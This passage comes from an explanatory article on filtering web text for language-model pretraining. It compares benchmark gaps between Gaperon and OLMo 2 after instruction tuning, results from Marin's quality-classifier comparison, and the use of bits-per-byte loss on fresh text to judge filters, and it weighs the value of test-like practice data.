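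Lack of practice at answering questions doesn't seem to be the main reason Gaperon scored lower than OLMo 2. Godey and colleagues fine-tuned Gaperon on Tulu 3, an open collection of instructions that they chose because it had worked well for OLMo 2. The two models, whose training data was filtered differently, therefore had fairly close to equal practice. The table shows the lead, in points, of OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model over Gaperon's 8-billion-parameter model.

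| Test | Base models | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 3.4 | 8.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8.3 | 12.9 |
| HellaSwag | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 17.9 | 11.8 |
| MMLU | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| Average | 9.9 | 9.3 |

After instruction tuning, OLMo 2's lead shrank on three tests, grew on two, and hardly changed on average. If the lead had come only from more practice, it should have shrunk a great deal. The comparison is rough, because general instructions are not practice for a particular test, the tuning recipes differed, and the researchers took the better of two prompt formats for the tuned models. But it suggests that most of OLMo 2's advantage came from something a round of instruction tuning couldn't supply.

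### Different examples win on different measures

Gaperon differs from its rivals in too many ways to isolate the filter. Marin, an open project for developing language models, ran a more controlled comparison. Its undated *Quality Classifier Comparison* used one pool of text, 42 billion tokens of FineWeb from a 2024 crawl, and one model design with 1.4 billion parameters. Every classifier learned from the same kind of ordinary web pages as negative examples and kept the top 20% of the pool. Only the positive examples changed:

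- ELI5 and OpenHermes 2.5, the mixture that won in DataComp-LM
- scientific papers, from a collection called peS2o
- Wikipedia
- MMLU questions
- StackExchange

StackExchange gave the best results in bits per byte, with Wikipedia close behind. Scientific papers and Wikipedia did especially well on the project's internal evaluation. The project names no set as best on everything. Wikipedia did well on both measures, but in DataComp-LM's comparison it trailed the question-and-answer mixture on DCLM Core.

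The project also found that adding more ELI5 data helped more than adding more OpenHermes data. This slightly favors the view that the winning mixture in DataComp-LM succeeded because of its good explanations, since ELI5 supplied the explanations and OpenHermes the instructions. However, the summary gives no scores, so readers can't tell whether the differences were larger than the noise between runs.

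### Loss on fresh text

Bits per byte works for whole documents as well as for the text of correct answers. If a model gives each token of a document of n bytes the probability p, given the text before it, then

bits per byte = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p,

and a lower value means better prediction. As a check on filters, this has real advantages. A developer can use documents written after the crawl, which cannot have leaked into it. Quiz practice gives little direct help with them, because they contain few quizzes. Every token counts, so the measure is less noisy than the number of correct answers on a few hundred questions.

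Zhang and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles, StackExchange posts and arXiv papers from 2025, after all their models had been released. Without extra practice, a model's rank by loss on these texts agreed only moderately with its benchmark rank, with an average τ of 0.48. With equal practice, agreement rose to 0.74. For base models, loss before any fine-tuning predicted the order of benchmark scores after fine-tuning quite well, with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51, because instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores and make prediction of ordinary text worse.

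Filter comparisons use base models, so measuring loss on fresh text might substitute for giving each model equal practice, and it would take less compute. The earlier warning about size applies here too, since larger models are better at both predicting text and taking tests. Nobody has shown that loss predicts how models of the same size rank when they are trained on differently filtered text.

Loss also depends on which text the developer chooses. Even across models of very different sizes, rankings on the three collections agreed only to a τ of about 0.76, so any two collections typically gave opposite orders for about one pair of models in eight. A filter that keeps more encyclopedia-like pages will lower the loss on new Wikipedia articles by giving the model practice at a type of text rather than a type of question. A filter can also improve test scores while making prediction worse,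 as Nait Saada and colleagues found for text they had taken as an example of high quality.

An average over all tokens is a poor measure of how well a model predicts the rare but important ones. Suppose a 1,000-byte solution to a physics problem depends on one number. A model that doubles the probability it assigns to that number saves one bit, which improves its score by 0.001 bits per byte. A model that is slightly better at predicting commas and common phrases could easily gain more.

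### In defense of practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task with training at altitude. Runners who trained at altitude were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 meters above sea level. The organizers didn't ban it, and athletes came to regard it as a good way to train in general. Practice at answering questions may also be useful beyond the test. People often ask language models questions, and a corpus full of clear explanations probably serves them better than one full of product listings. A developer who removed everything resembling a test from the training data would also remove much of what users want.

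But the value of such practice depends on how easily a model can get it another way. Developers rarely release a base model without further training, and 30 million tokens of fine-tuning were enough to remove a 7-point difference on MMLU. Discarding 90% of a crawl to gain the same skill is wasteful, especially if the filter throws out code or stories that the developer will later want. A filter is worth more if the text it keeps teaches the model knowledge, which a short round of fine-tuning can't easily replace.

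Judged writing quality and loss are also proxies, and they could become unreliable in the same way as benchmarks if developers used them to choose filters. Choosing filters by a judge model's grades would soon fill corpora with whatever that judge rates highly. The five qualities that Godey and colleagues grade do not include factual accuracy, so a fluent and confident error could score well. Selecting by loss on Wikipedia would favor encyclopedic prose. These measures are most useful when a developer has chosen the filter by some other means. If that filter then raises the benchmark average but worsens both measures, the developer has a reason to look at what it removed.
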